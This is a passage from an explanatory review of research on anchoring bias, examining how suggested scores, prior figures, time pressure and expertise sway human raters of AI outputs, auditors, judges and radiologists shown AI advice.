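Participants may have remembered each anchor, or formed an estimate when they first saw it, and in either case scale distortion could still explain part of the effect. The result also does not transfer fully to severity ratings. A rubric only loosely defines a 7, whereas a metre has a fixed length, so an anchor can more easily shift what a 7 means. Bahník accepts that scale distortion explains the influence of one estimate on the next better than rival accounts do, and a rater working through a batch of outputs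 also makes one estimate after another.

The view that anchors shift how people use a scale also predicts that an anchor on one scale should not affect judgements on another. Harris and Speekenbrink tested this in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, which Bahník cites as showing that anchors can affect judgements across scales under certain conditions. A shift in the use of one scale cannot explain such an effect.

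### The anchor as a hint

In the last account, the rater treats the 8 as evidence and combines it with her own rough impression. The calculation is the same one an auditor can use to weigh last year's figure, with the rater's typical error replacing the sampling error and the reviewer's replacing the yearly change. If her unaided scores are typically off by 2 points and the reviewer's by 1.4, and their errors are independent, the 8 should get a weight of about two thirds. The best score is then 7, so her score of 7 is correct. If both are typically off by 2 points, the best score is 6.5, and she has moved slightly too far towards the 8.

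An anchor can also affect people's judgements without them reasoning that it is informative. Chapman and Johnson credit Jacowitz and Kahneman with the idea that people treat an anchor as a candidate answer and briefly believe it, even if they go on to reject it. This would explain why a number from a wheel of fortune has any effect even though nobody has a reason to give it weight.

The rater's own uncertainty matters under either explanation. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* reports 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, which relied on people's judgements being more variable, or noisier, for large quantities than for small ones. Anchoring effects grew with the size of the quantities, which included the number of dots in a picture and the most people would pay for hotels and doughnuts. Comparisons of relevant and irrelevant anchors showed that noise amplified an existing bias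 rather than creating it. Anchors should therefore sway a rater most on the answers she finds hardest to score.

### What each account predicts

All the accounts can explain the same 7, but they make different predictions about what would change it. The theorists have not spelled out every prediction in the table, and some follow only from how each process is supposed to work.

| Account | More time | More knowledge | A more extreme anchor | Being told the anchor is too high |
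|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Helps until a score seems plausible | Helps, as fewer scores seem plausible | Larger effect if the rater runs out of steps | Helps, especially with an incentive to be accurate |
| Selective accessibility | Little help, and may yield more evidence for the anchor | Could help or hurt | Limited, as people can reject an absurd anchor without seeking evidence | May help, as there is less reason to ask whether the anchor fits |
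| Scale distortion | No help | Helps if it is knowledge of the scale | Probably a larger effect | Little help |
| Hint plus own estimate | Helps if the rater's own estimate improves | Helps | Larger effect until the hint looks unreliable | Helps, as it rules out the higher scores |

Selective accessibility does not clearly predict whether knowledge weakens or strengthens anchoring. Someone who knows a lot has more facts that contradict a wrong anchor, but also more facts that could seem to support it. Chapman and Johnson predicted that listing an item's features beforehand would strengthen anchoring, because people would have more material from which to select support for the anchor. Their fifth experiment supported this prediction.

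### Knowing which way to move

For years, the main argument against insufficient adjustment was that paying people for accuracy did little to reduce anchoring. If people stop adjusting to avoid effort, payment should make them adjust more. Epley and Gilovich found that incentives did reduce anchoring when people supplied the anchor themselves, such as by starting from 1776 to estimate the year George Washington was elected. Many psychologists concluded that people adjust from their own anchors but not from ones they are given.

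Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, offered another explanation. People who start from 1776 know that the answer is later, but people who are given an anchor often don't know whether it is too high or too low. When they try harder, they may therefore decide they have already moved too far and go back. In one study, students estimated the distance from Detroit to Phoenix after seeing an anchor of 1,200 miles. Only 27% of those who had not been told which way to adjust thought they had stopped too close to the anchor, compared with 51% of those who had been told.

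The main test had 249 students answer ten questions with high or low anchors. Some learned whether the true value was above or below each anchor, and some could win $100 for the most accurate answers. The average anchoring index was 0.51 without the direction and 0.32 with it. Telling people the direction rules out every answer on the wrong side of the anchor, so that drop alone is not evidence of adjustment. The effect of the prize is better evidence, because it reduced anchoring on all ten questions when students knew the direction but made no overall difference when they didn't. The statistical support for this contrast was modest, falling just inside or outside the usual threshold depending on the analysis.

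A later study in the same paper reversed the usual pattern for anchors that people supply themselves. Some participants estimated the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human, and others estimated the average body temperature of a bobcat. Both groups tended to start from normal human temperature, but only the first knew whether to adjust up or down. When Simmons and colleagues offered a prize and a chance to revise, the first group moved further from the anchor and the second moved back towards it.

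If this is right, a bonus for accuracy is poorly suited to a rater who cannot tell whether the 8 is too harsh or too lenient. She may well use the extra effort to persuade herself to move back towards it. Simmons and colleagues also point out that adjustment and selective accessibility are compatible. The rater could look for evidence that fits the 8 and then adjust too little from that score.

### A test of many predictions at once

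*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, the preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, tested predictions from several theories together. Besides its findings on informative anchors, extreme anchors and rewards, the study found that anchoring was stronger when people had a demanding second task. Anchoring was weaker when the researchers used a technique meant to reduce bias, and among people who felt they knew more about a question.

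Other changes made little or no difference, including making the anchor more or less precise, telling people about the direction of the answer, and putting a page break between the anchor and the estimate. The page-break result suggests that a labelling team would gain little by moving a suggested score to the screen before the rating form. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier report that includes the same experiment, adds that anchors from a different dimension changed the size of the effect, as in the Brandenburg Gate study.

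The metastudy concludes that the overall pattern fits insufficient adjustment and the noise account best, and selective accessibility less well. The pattern also fits poorly with the attitudinal perspective, which treats an anchor rather like a persuasive message. The case for adjustment rests largely on the demanding second task, because adjusting takes effort and a distracted person should do less of it. The noise account explains why higher self-rated knowledge goes with weaker anchoring, though the researchers could not assign knowledge at random.

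Some evidence conflicts with the adjustment explanation. Röseler (2024) reports three replications of Epley and Gilovich's experiments, with 657 people in total, in which a second task did not change the size of the anchoring effect. The metastudy was three times as large, so it could have detected a smaller effect, but the findings conflict on the result that the adjustment explanation depends on most.

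The small effect of directional information is also hard to reconcile with Simmons and colleagues' drop from 0.51 to 0.32. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* linked such information to weaker anchoring, so its results conflict with the experiment's here, as they do on rewards. However, Simmons and colleagues' central claim is about direction and reward combined, and the two could matter together even if each has little effect alone.

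Scale distortion has a more basic problem. If any number on a scale can shift it, an arbitrary number should affect judgements about as much as an informative one. But the metastudy and the meta-analysis both found weaker effects from less informative anchors, which fits with people treating anchors partly as hints. Hints cannot be the whole explanation either, since the slot-machine numbers in Prague shifted people's judgements a good deal.

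### Evidence from eye movements

In most of these tests, researchers infer people's thought process from their final answers. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, instead tracked people's eyes while they decided. In their first experiment, 97 participants from Tsinghua University answered general-knowledge questions, estimated product prices from pictures and reviews, and estimated quantities in images. Only some of them saw anchors.

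Yu and colleagues treated wide pupils and infrequent blinking as signs of the mental effort that adjustment requires. Both signs appeared only in the price task, where the pupil result fell short of the usual threshold for significance. In the other two tasks, people who saw anchors tended, if anything, to blink more. The researchers treated quick, wide-ranging eye movements as a sign of selective accessibility. In the price task, people who saw anchors made 8.8 rapid eye movements per unit of time, compared with 7.5 for people who didn't, and spent less time looking at the relevant material. The quantity task gave a similar result.

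However, faster searching is weak evidence for selective accessibility. The theory is about which information people find, and faster eye movements do not show that people given a high anchor focused on the features that make a product look expensive. People who saw an anchor had also answered a comparison question first, so they may have searched faster because they already knew the material.

In the second experiment, 31 people answered general-knowledge questions with anchors at different distances from the truth. When the anchor was further from the truth, their answers were further from the anchor, they took longer, their pupils were wider and they blinked less. The greater distance between answer and anchor is weak evidence of adjustment, because someone who ignored the anchors would also give answers further from the more distant ones. The extra effort and time are better evidence.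 But Strack and Mussweiler had also found that people took longer to give an estimate after an extreme anchor, and they explained this without any adjustment. In their explanation, people can dismiss an absurd anchor without thinking about the subject, so they only start thinking about it when they have to give an estimate.

Yu and colleagues conclude that both processes occur and that how much each contributes depends on the task. This is plausible and fits the mixed record of each theory on its own, but their measurements do not separate the two processes cleanly.

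### Why the cause matters for raters

If the rater said 7 because she ran out of time while still adjusting, a longer time limit would bring her closer to 5, but it wouldn't help if she had already found a score she could accept. If she has collected only evidence that fits the 8, she needs a reason to look for evidence that doesn't. Chapman and Johnson found that asking people how an item differed from the anchor reduced anchoring, while asking how it was similar had no effect, presumably because they were already thinking about similarities. If she is using the 8 as a hint, she needs to know how reliable the earlier reviewer is.

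Clearer labels on the scale, such as a sample answer for each score, help only if the earlier score of 8 has changed what the numbers mean to the rater. A labelling team can check this by showing the earlier score to a random subset of raters and asking all raters to pick, from a set of unnumbered sample answers, the one about as harmful as the answer they are rating. If both groups pick the same sample but give different scores, the earlier score has changed how raters use the scale, and labels should help. If the raters who saw the 8 also pick a more harmful sample, the anchor has changed their view of the answer itself, and better labels will not correct that.

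## Time pressure and workload

Labellers often work through long queues, and auditors have to finish by a filing date. If people adjust away from an anchor step by step, hurrying them should leave their judgements closer to it, because they have time for fewer steps. Giving labellers and auditors more time costs money, so it matters whether this prediction is true. The evidence conflicts, partly because researchers have tested different kinds of pressure.

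### The cost of another step

People may stop adjusting early even without a deadline, because they value their time. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) sets out a model in which people stop when the reduction in error from another step wouldn't be worth the time it takes.

Suppose a rater starts from a suggested score of 8 and would settle on 4 if she had unlimited time. Each step of adjustment closes half of the remaining distance. She loses 10 pence of her bonus for each point of error, and each step takes time worth 4 pence to her.

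| Step | Score after the step | Remaining error | Saving from the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 20p |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 10p |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5p |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 2.5p |

The fourth step would reduce the error penalty by less than the value of the time it takes, so she stops at 4.5. If her time becomes twice as valuable, the third step isn't worth taking either, and she stops at 5. If the penalty for errors then doubles too, she goes back to three steps. A real rater doesn't know her final answer in advance, so the model uses the average reduction in penalty she can expect.

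On this view, stopping early can be a sensible trade of accuracy for speed, though perhaps only for the rater. A labeller paid a fixed sum per item earns less per hour if she spends longer on each one, while a wrong label mostly harms whoever uses the data.

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested the model by showing participants a bus timetable and the time someone reached the stop, then asking them to predict when that person would depart. Participants started each prediction with 100 points, which were worth money. In some conditions they lost 30 points per second, in others 10 points per unit of error, and in others both or neither. There was no deadline, but at 30 points per second they would lose all 100 in just over three seconds.

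In the first experiment, with 24 people in the analysis, participants had to find their own starting point. In the second, with 43, they first said whether the person would depart before or after a given time, which served as the anchor. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how much of the distance from the anchor to the actual departure time participants covered.

| Penalty | Own anchor | Anchor provided |
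|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 30% |
| For errors only | 58% | 44% |
| For time only | 20% | 25% |
| For both | 43% | 32% |

The results match the model's predictions. People adjusted less when time was expensive and more when errors were.

However, these percentages measure adjustment only indirectly. Lieder and colleagues calculated them from how closely people's predictions tracked the actual departure times. Anyone who hurried and paid less attention to the timetable would get a lower figure, with or without an anchor. In the second experiment, the same calculation gave average starting points only 3 minutes apart: 9.7 minutes after a low anchor and 12.7 after a high one. The anchors were as far apart as the two buses (20 minutes in the researchers' example), so most people probably did not start from them. The experiments show that people give up accuracy for speed when speed is rewarded,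 but they are weaker evidence that people do so by taking fewer steps away from an anchor.

### Four studies with time limits

Röseler and colleagues tested time pressure more directly by setting time limits. They found no effect on anchoring in four preregistered studies, which used four different tasks and had 898 participants in total.

In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of up to 30 rivers. Each river came with a hint that its true length was above or below some number, the anchor. About half of the participants had two minutes for the whole list, less than the fastest person in a pilot had needed, and the rest had no limit. Only the first six rivers counted. On average, estimates were 1,629 km higher after high anchors than after low ones with the time limit, and 1,507 km higher without it. Both gaps are large, but the difference between them is tiny (d = 0.09) and could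 easily be due to chance.

People with the time limit seem to have worked at a normal pace and left the list unfinished. Most of them completed only 12 to 17 rivers in a median time of 124 seconds, or roughly 7 to 10 seconds per river. Those without it took a median of 266 seconds for nearly all 30, or about 9 seconds per river. People with the limit reported feeling much more time pressure than the others, but were no more likely to say they had hurried.

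The second study controlled the time for each question. Its 290 participants estimated distances between European cities by clicking on a line that ran from 0 to 1,300 km. They had 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds, and an arrow on the line marked the anchor. This time, estimates moved away from the anchors. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered the average estimate by about 56 km, and the time limit made no difference.

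The hints may explain the reversal. For a true distance of 411 km, the low anchor was about 247 km. Participants who learned that the answer was more than 247 km, and saw a line that ran to 1,300 km, had far more room to overestimate than to underestimate. Average estimates for these cities were above 600 km after the low anchor and around 440 km after the high one. Röseler and colleagues also point out that participants could click only in the last two seconds, whatever the time limit. People with 22 seconds had longer to think, but the same two seconds to answer.

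In the third study, 60 people in a laboratory looked at a grid of "b"s and "d"s for two seconds. They then chose between two possible counts of the "b"s, one correct and the other closer to an anchor they had seen earlier. In half of the trials, they had one second to choose. The anchor did not significantly affect their choices, with or without the time limit. Accuracy was lowest when people had both an anchor and a time limit, as the prediction implies, but the pattern was not statistically significant. With only 60 of the planned 100 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

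The fourth study is the best test of the four. Its 368 participants answered three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, such as the height of the tallest redwood, after seeing a high or low number that the researchers presented as another participant's answer. Some had at most seven seconds to respond once that number disappeared. The limit did make people faster, as they took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 seconds for those without a limit. Anchoring was strong in both groups and did not differ significantly between them. However, the researchers excluded 52 people who had missed the seven-second limit, and the pressure may have affected these people most.

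Pooling the studies gives a correlation of 0.02 between time pressure and the strength of anchoring, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. These studies do not justify Röseler and colleagues' conclusion that the insufficient adjustment model is wrong in its current form. Two of them produced no ordinary anchoring for a time limit to strengthen, and in the river study the limit barely changed people's pace. The evidence against the model therefore comes mostly from the three questions in the fourth study.

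Röseler and colleagues raise further doubts themselves. People under pressure might take their steps faster instead of taking fewer. The steps might also be so quick that four seconds is enough for all of them, although the researchers think this unlikely. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, and most were students or members of the public answering questions outside their work. But if adjustment is that fast, a labelling team has little reason to worry that time pressure will cut it short.

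### Doing two things at once

A heavy workload can also divide a rater's attention, as when she has to answer messages while scoring. Psychologists simulate this with a second task, such as remembering a string of digits. Epley and Gilovich reported that a second task, time pressure and alcohol each made people adjust less. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found the same effect for a second task.

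Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, repeated Epley and Gilovich's experiments and found no effect of cognitive load on anchoring. They also found that anchoring was no weaker among people who had been warned about it or who enjoy effortful thinking. This was true both for anchors people supplied themselves and for those the researchers gave them. Kroworsch and colleagues also failed to reproduce the effect of a warning in 2021, according to FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

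Since the metastudy was much larger, a small effect of divided attention could explain both results. That effect could occur without unfinished adjustment, because a person with a second task may have plenty of time but recall less of what she knows, which makes her estimate less certain. The experiments in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* suggest that this uncertainty alone would strengthen anchoring. A deadline might not have the same effect if she can recall what she knows within a few seconds.

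Interruptions may therefore do more harm than a time limit when raters work from memory. But in most labelling and auditing, people work from material in front of them, which takes time to read.

### Hurried people and AI advice

Experiments with AI advice usually do involve material to read. In an early example, *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues had 47 crowdworkers predict whether students would pass a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as study hours and past failures, along with an AI's prediction. They had practised on 15 students beforehand, and the researchers had told them the AI was 85% accurate.

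The researchers reversed correct AI predictions for eight of the 36 students in the main test. Participants disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per student, and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. They had to wait until the time was up before moving on, so they couldn't save time by answering early. For the other students, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time under either time limit.

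Rastogi and colleagues interpret the result as people adjusting further from the anchor when they have more time. But no group made predictions without the AI. People working alone might also have made more mistakes in 10 seconds than in 25, because 10 seconds is barely enough to read ten facts. The extra time may have helped participants form their own view rather than move away from the AI's.

Their second experiment gave people 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence in its prediction and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. This helped people reject wrong predictions that the AI was unsure about, at least when they could see its confidence. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the researchers divided the time equally or at random.

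In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people solved logic puzzles by choosing medicines for sick aliens. The larger experiment had 316 participants, some of whom worked against visible timers. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation before making their own choice answered faster and followed wrong advice more often than people in the other conditions. The researchers found no such pattern among people without timers.

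In a smaller experiment with 159 people, the timers appeared and disappeared every five minutes. Once people had worked under time pressure, their behaviour changed little when the timers went away. A labeller who learns to accept suggestions during a rush might therefore keep doing so afterwards, though the experiment lasted only 20 minutes.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. The average shift towards the AI's estimate was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, where 0 means keeping one's own earlier estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's.

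That rise may be justified, because people should give more weight to advice when their own estimates become less reliable. The countdown increased the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 points with the AI's help. Hasty and erratic answers can also raise the average score, because the scale counts any change from the first estimate as movement towards the AI, even a change in the opposite direction.

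The countdown did not make harmful reversals more common. In about 7% of assisted estimates, both with and without the countdown, people who had been right alone switched to the wrong side of a clinical threshold when the AI was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues report that these mistakes were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. But each condition had only 19 such mistakes, and their sizes varied so much that chance could easily explain the difference.

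*Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much people depend on AI tools, and treats it as settled that people rely on them more when short of time. It tests the measure by giving programmers either one hour or four for the same tasks, on the grounds that a valid measure should give higher scores to those with less time. But Rosbach and colleagues cite another experiment in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. This makes sense if checking the advice takes time that people could spend on the task itself.

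Taking longer over a decision doesn't always mean relying less on the AI's advice. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who spent longer on a decision were generally better at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong. But the high-stakes group took longer and still tended to defer to wrong advice more often, although the difference between the groups was not significant. Participants chose how long to spend, so harder cases or greater self-doubt could have affected both their time and their answers.

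### Copying instead of adjusting

The experiments with AI advice appear to contradict the four studies by Röseler and colleagues, but hurried people can end up close to a suggestion without adjusting from it, by skipping the evidence and copying the suggestion.

Suppose ten raters would each give an answer a 4 if they read it carefully, but they see a suggested score of 8 and have very little time. If all ten start at 8 and have only adjusted to 6 when time runs out, their average is 6. If five copy the 8 without reading the answer and the other five read it and give it a 4, the average is also 6. The anchoring effect is two points in both cases, but slightly more time per item would help more in the first case, because the five who copied the 8 in the second case need a reason to read the answer.

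The amount of reading a task requires could explain why time limits seem to matter in some experiments and not in others. Someone guessing the height of a redwood has nothing to read and probably recalls what little she knows within seconds. But judging a student's record or solving a puzzle requires working through the material first, and a short limit may leave the AI's answer as the only one she has. No experiment here varied both the time limit and the amount of reading, so this is only a plausible explanation.

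Numerical scores can distinguish copying from adjusting, unlike the pass-or-fail and medicine tasks, which have no halfway point between their two categories. A labelling team could randomly assign raters short or long time limits, with or without suggested scores, and look at the individual scores as well as the averages. Copying would produce a cluster of scores exactly on the suggestion, while insufficient adjustment would produce scores between the suggestion and the raters' unaided view. The scores given without suggestions would show how much the short limit alone reduces accuracy.

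### What a deadline changes in an audit

Because auditors work for weeks rather than seconds, a deadline is more likely to reduce the evidence they collect than to interrupt a mental adjustment. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017) reviews research on how auditors respond to time pressure. It distinguishes between time budgets, which a firm can increase, and deadlines, which it usually can't move.

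Moderate pressure may improve judgement. Pietsch and Messier describe an experiment in which it made auditors concentrate on the relevant evidence, so irrelevant details influenced them less. They propose that performance rises with pressure up to a point and then falls as people become anxious, and that the fall begins at a lower level of pressure in complex tasks. The evidence from auditing is mixed. Some studies find only a decline, possibly because ordinary audits already involve moderate pressure.

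Under heavier pressure, people can work faster or use less of the available information. Studies in the review found that auditors:

- tested fewer items and in less depth, though they covered as many areas;
- left part of a sample untested when the risk of error seemed low;
- concentrated on the number and size of errors, and paid less attention to signs that the errors were deliberate.

None of these findings measures anchoring, but collecting less evidence gives a prior figure more influence. The auditor whose client has started selling to riskier customers had a best estimate of 6.4%, because the correct weights were 0.2 on last year's 4% and 0.8 on the 7% in her sample. If a deadline forces her to test only a quarter as many items, her typical sampling error doubles from 2 points to 4, which is as large as the typical yearly change. The correct weight on last year's figure then rises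 to 0.5, and if the smaller sample also shows 7%, her best estimate falls to 5.5%.

She has weighed the evidence correctly both times, but the deadline has moved her estimate almost a percentage point closer to last year's figure. More time to think at the end would not help her, because she needs a larger sample.

When hurried auditors do less testing in areas that last year's file rated low-risk, they may also be less likely to discover that a rating was wrong. Cutting back is reasonable when current evidence supports the rating, but risky when the auditor has simply carried it over.

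Clients can add to the pressure. Pietsch and Messier cite interviews in which companies' staff said they knew they could leave auditors less time by setting earlier deadlines or delaying evidence. An AI developer that hands over its test results shortly before a release would put outside reviewers under the same pressure, even unintentionally. They would have the developer's risk rating from the start but little time to test it.

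Warning auditors early about time limits appears to help. In an experiment on checking stock, auditors who learned of the limit while still planning performed better, mainly because they spent more of their time on the most effective tests. The improvement was greater when they were also explicitly told to design better procedures. This is a reason for safety reviewers to decide early which of the developer's claims most need independent testing, and to reserve time for those tests.

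## Whether expertise protects raters

Safety teams often bring in specialists, such as chemists or security researchers, to judge outputs that ordinary labellers can't assess. Experiments with estate agents, judges and radiologists show that specialists are not immune to anchoring, so a team can't assume it is safe to show them suggested scores and earlier figures. Whether specialists anchor less than other people seems to depend on their kind of expertise.

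### Three kinds of expertise

"Expertise" can mean at least three things. A rater may know the answer, or enough to rule out most wrong ones. She may have spent years in the job. Or she may be skilled with the rating scale, so that she knows what a 7 means and applies it consistently. Someone who has scored outputs for ten years without ever finding out which scores were right is experienced, and perhaps skilled with the scale, but may judge a difficult answer no better than when she started.

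Most accounts of anchoring predict that only knowing the answer protects a rater. On the insufficient adjustment account, a rater who would have said 5 but saw an earlier score of 8 adjusts down from 8 and stops at 7, the first score she finds plausible. A specialist who finds only 4 to 6 plausible would continue down to 6.

Knowledge has a similar effect if people treat the anchor as a hint. If the earlier reviewer is still typically off by 1.4 points, but knowledge cuts the rater's own typical error from 2 points to 0.7, she should give the reviewer's score of 8 less weight. The correct weight falls from about two thirds to one fifth, and her best score falls from 7 to 5.6.

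A rater's years in the job don't change either calculation unless they have made her more accurate. Skill with the rating scale helps mainly if anchoring works through scale distortion. The selective accessibility account makes no clear prediction about whether even knowledge helps.

People can also know a subject well without knowing the answer to a particular question. In one experiment, 106 psychology students studied a list of 16 African countries. Some saw each country's population. Others saw the same populations in a separate list, so they learned the range of figures but not which country each belonged to. The rest saw either the countries ranked by population, without figures, or each country's capital.

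All the students then estimated populations after considering an anchor of 8 million or 70 million. Those who had seen the figures anchored less, even if they couldn't match the figures to countries. Those who had learned only the ranking anchored about as much as those who had learned capitals. A chemist may likewise know which of two answers is more dangerous without knowing whether that answer should get a 5 or a 7 under the rubric, and an earlier score could still sway her.

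In *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, Mayer and Rebholz also created expertise in the laboratory, by training some participants before they estimated quantities by eye. In two preregistered experiments with 567 people, trained participants anchored less than untrained ones. Because the researchers decided who received training, this is better evidence that knowledge reduces anchoring than the finding that people who feel knowledgeable anchor less. The preprint of the same research describes the results as mostly consistent with both insufficient adjustment and scale distortion, so they do not identify the cause. Training before a visual task is also very different from a career in auditing, although it isolates the part of a career that should affect anchoring.

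### Estate agents and judges

The classic studies of experts tested professionals without measuring whether they knew the answer. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale asked estate agents and students to value a house, and varied only the listing price they were shown. Agents who saw the highest listing price, $149,900, valued the house at $128,754 on average, according to the property website EdgeProp. People who saw higher prices tended to give higher valuations, though these agents clearly didn't just copy the listing price.

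In the meta-analysis *The Anchoring Effect*, Townson (2019) converted the results of both experiments into correlations between the anchor and the valuation. A correlation of 0 would mean that the listing price made no difference.

| Experiment | Students | Estate agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 (48 people) | 0.60 (21 people) |
| 2 | 0.60 (54 people) | 0.52 (47 people) |

Researchers often cite this work as evidence that experts and amateurs are equally susceptible to anchoring. The agents' correlations were slightly lower in both experiments, by 0.04 and 0.08, but chance could easily explain those differences in groups this small. The experiments could also have missed a moderate advantage for the agents because the groups were so small.

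The listing price is also an informative anchor. EdgeProp points out that sellers usually set it on the advice of an agent who has looked at recent sales. An agent who moves towards that price may be making sensible use of a colleague's opinion. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later study of agents and students, reports an anchoring index of 67% for the agents. That is higher than the 49% for Jacowitz and Kahneman's trivia questions, but nobody knows how much of the agents' anchoring was error.

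Experience may do little to correct any anchoring error. An estate agent eventually learns what a house sold for, but the buyer saw the listing price too. If the listing price influenced the buyer, the sale price will seem to confirm a valuation that was also influenced by the listing price.

A dice throw carries no information about a crime, so it makes a cleaner test. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked experienced legal professionals to choose a sentence after seeing a high or low sentencing demand. In one experiment the demand came from an irrelevant source, and in another the researchers told participants it was random. In the last, participants set the demand themselves by throwing dice that the researchers had loaded.

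All three experiments found anchoring. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, list standardised differences between the high and low groups of 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80, with 42, 39 and 52 participants. The dice had about as much effect as the average anchor in research generally, although random anchors usually have less effect. This is possibly because the number took the form of a sentencing demand, which legal professionals are used to taking seriously.

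Englich and colleagues report that expertise and experience did not reduce the anchoring effect, but their three experiments had only 133 participants in total. If half of them were highly experienced, and experience cut the effect from 0.8 to 0.4 standard deviations, the difference between the halves would be little more than one standard error, so the researchers could easily have missed it. Sentencing also has no set of correct answers to check against, so a judge may have handed down thousands of sentences without being told which were correct.

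*Combined anchoring* (2021), a later preregistered experiment, supports the general finding with a larger sample. In it, 475 German law students read detailed case material with recommendations from the prosecution and the defence. Both recommendations influenced the students' sentences, and their order made no difference. The data best fitted the explanation that each recommendation swayed different people. The experiment does not replicate the dice experiment, because the participants were students and a lawyer's recommendation, unlike a dice roll, can carry real information.

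*Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (Orr and Guthrie, 2006) describes an experiment that, unlike these sentencing experiments, shows how far a single number moved judges from the decision they would have made without it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski gave trial judges a case about injuries from a car accident. Some judges learned that the injured person's lawyer had demanded $10 million in settlement talks, while others learned only that the client wanted a lot of money. The median award was $1 million in the first group and $700,000 in the second, even though settlement talks are inadmissible at trial and the judges should have ignored the demand.

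The single-anchor formula gives an index of only 0.03, because $10 million is so far from what the judges would otherwise have awarded. But the median award was still $300,000 higher. The average award rose much more, from $808,000 to $2.21 million, which suggests that the anchor raised some judges' awards a lot and many others' little or not at all.

### What the meta-analyses found

Three meta-analyses have compared experts with non-experts, and their results differ even on which group shows stronger anchoring. Higher numbers in the table mean stronger anchoring, but correlations and standardised differences are on different scales, so they can't be compared with each other.

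| Research covered | Measure | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation (2006) | Correlation | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| All fields (2019) | Correlation | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Law only (2019) | Correlation | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Law, an anchor against none (2021) | Standardised difference | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Law, high anchor against low (2021) | Standardised difference | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Orr and Guthrie's figures for negotiation suggest that experience helps, but the average correlation they report for experienced negotiators, 0.37, can't be right. The paper lists only two samples of experienced negotiators, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.39, and no weighted average of the two can be below 0.39. Weighted by sample size, the average is 0.52, almost the same as for novices. Orr and Guthrie also caution that few of the studies included experienced negotiators.

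Townson instead found stronger anchoring among experts. However, the expert samples averaged 54 people and the amateur samples 131. Small studies tend to need large effects to reach statistical significance, and journals publish significant results more readily. The published expert studies may therefore exaggerate the effect more than the amateur ones. In Northcraft and Neale's experiments, where both groups did the same task, the experts did not anchor more.

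The most thorough comparison for law is a meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues, which covers 29 studies with 2,177 legal professionals and 6,372 laypeople. The professionals anchored a little less, both in studies with a control group and in studies that compared high and low anchors, but neither difference was statistically significant. The professionals included 244 law students, which may have diluted any benefit of experience. The meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias. Correcting for it reduced the overall effect from 0.58 to 0.40 in studies with a control group, and from 0.91 to 0.62 in studies that compared high and low anchors.

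All three meta-analyses mostly compare experts in some studies with amateurs in others, and the two groups saw different cases and anchors. They also sort people by occupation. If knowing the answer is what protects people, an occupation will predict anchoring only as well as it predicts that knowledge. This would explain why training reduced anchoring in the laboratory while professional status has no consistent effect.

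Experts may also respond differently to an anchor's precision. In five experiments, Loschelder and colleagues found that high precision strengthened an anchor's effect on amateurs but weakened its effect on experts. A suggested severity score of 7.43 might therefore sway a novice more than a 7 would, while a specialist might doubt that harm can be measured to two decimal places.

### Clinicians shown an AI's reading

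Medical images often have a reference answer, so researchers can check whether experience helps people reject a wrong suggestion. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from an AI system and classified them using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for reporting breast scan findings.

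The radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inside Precision Medicine, a news outlet, reports the accuracy of the least and most experienced groups.

| Radiologists | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | Almost 80% | Under 20% |
| Very experienced (over 15 years on average) | 82% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. When the suggestion was right, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so a labelling team that checked its raters only on items with correct suggestions would see hardly any difference between a specialist and a beginner.

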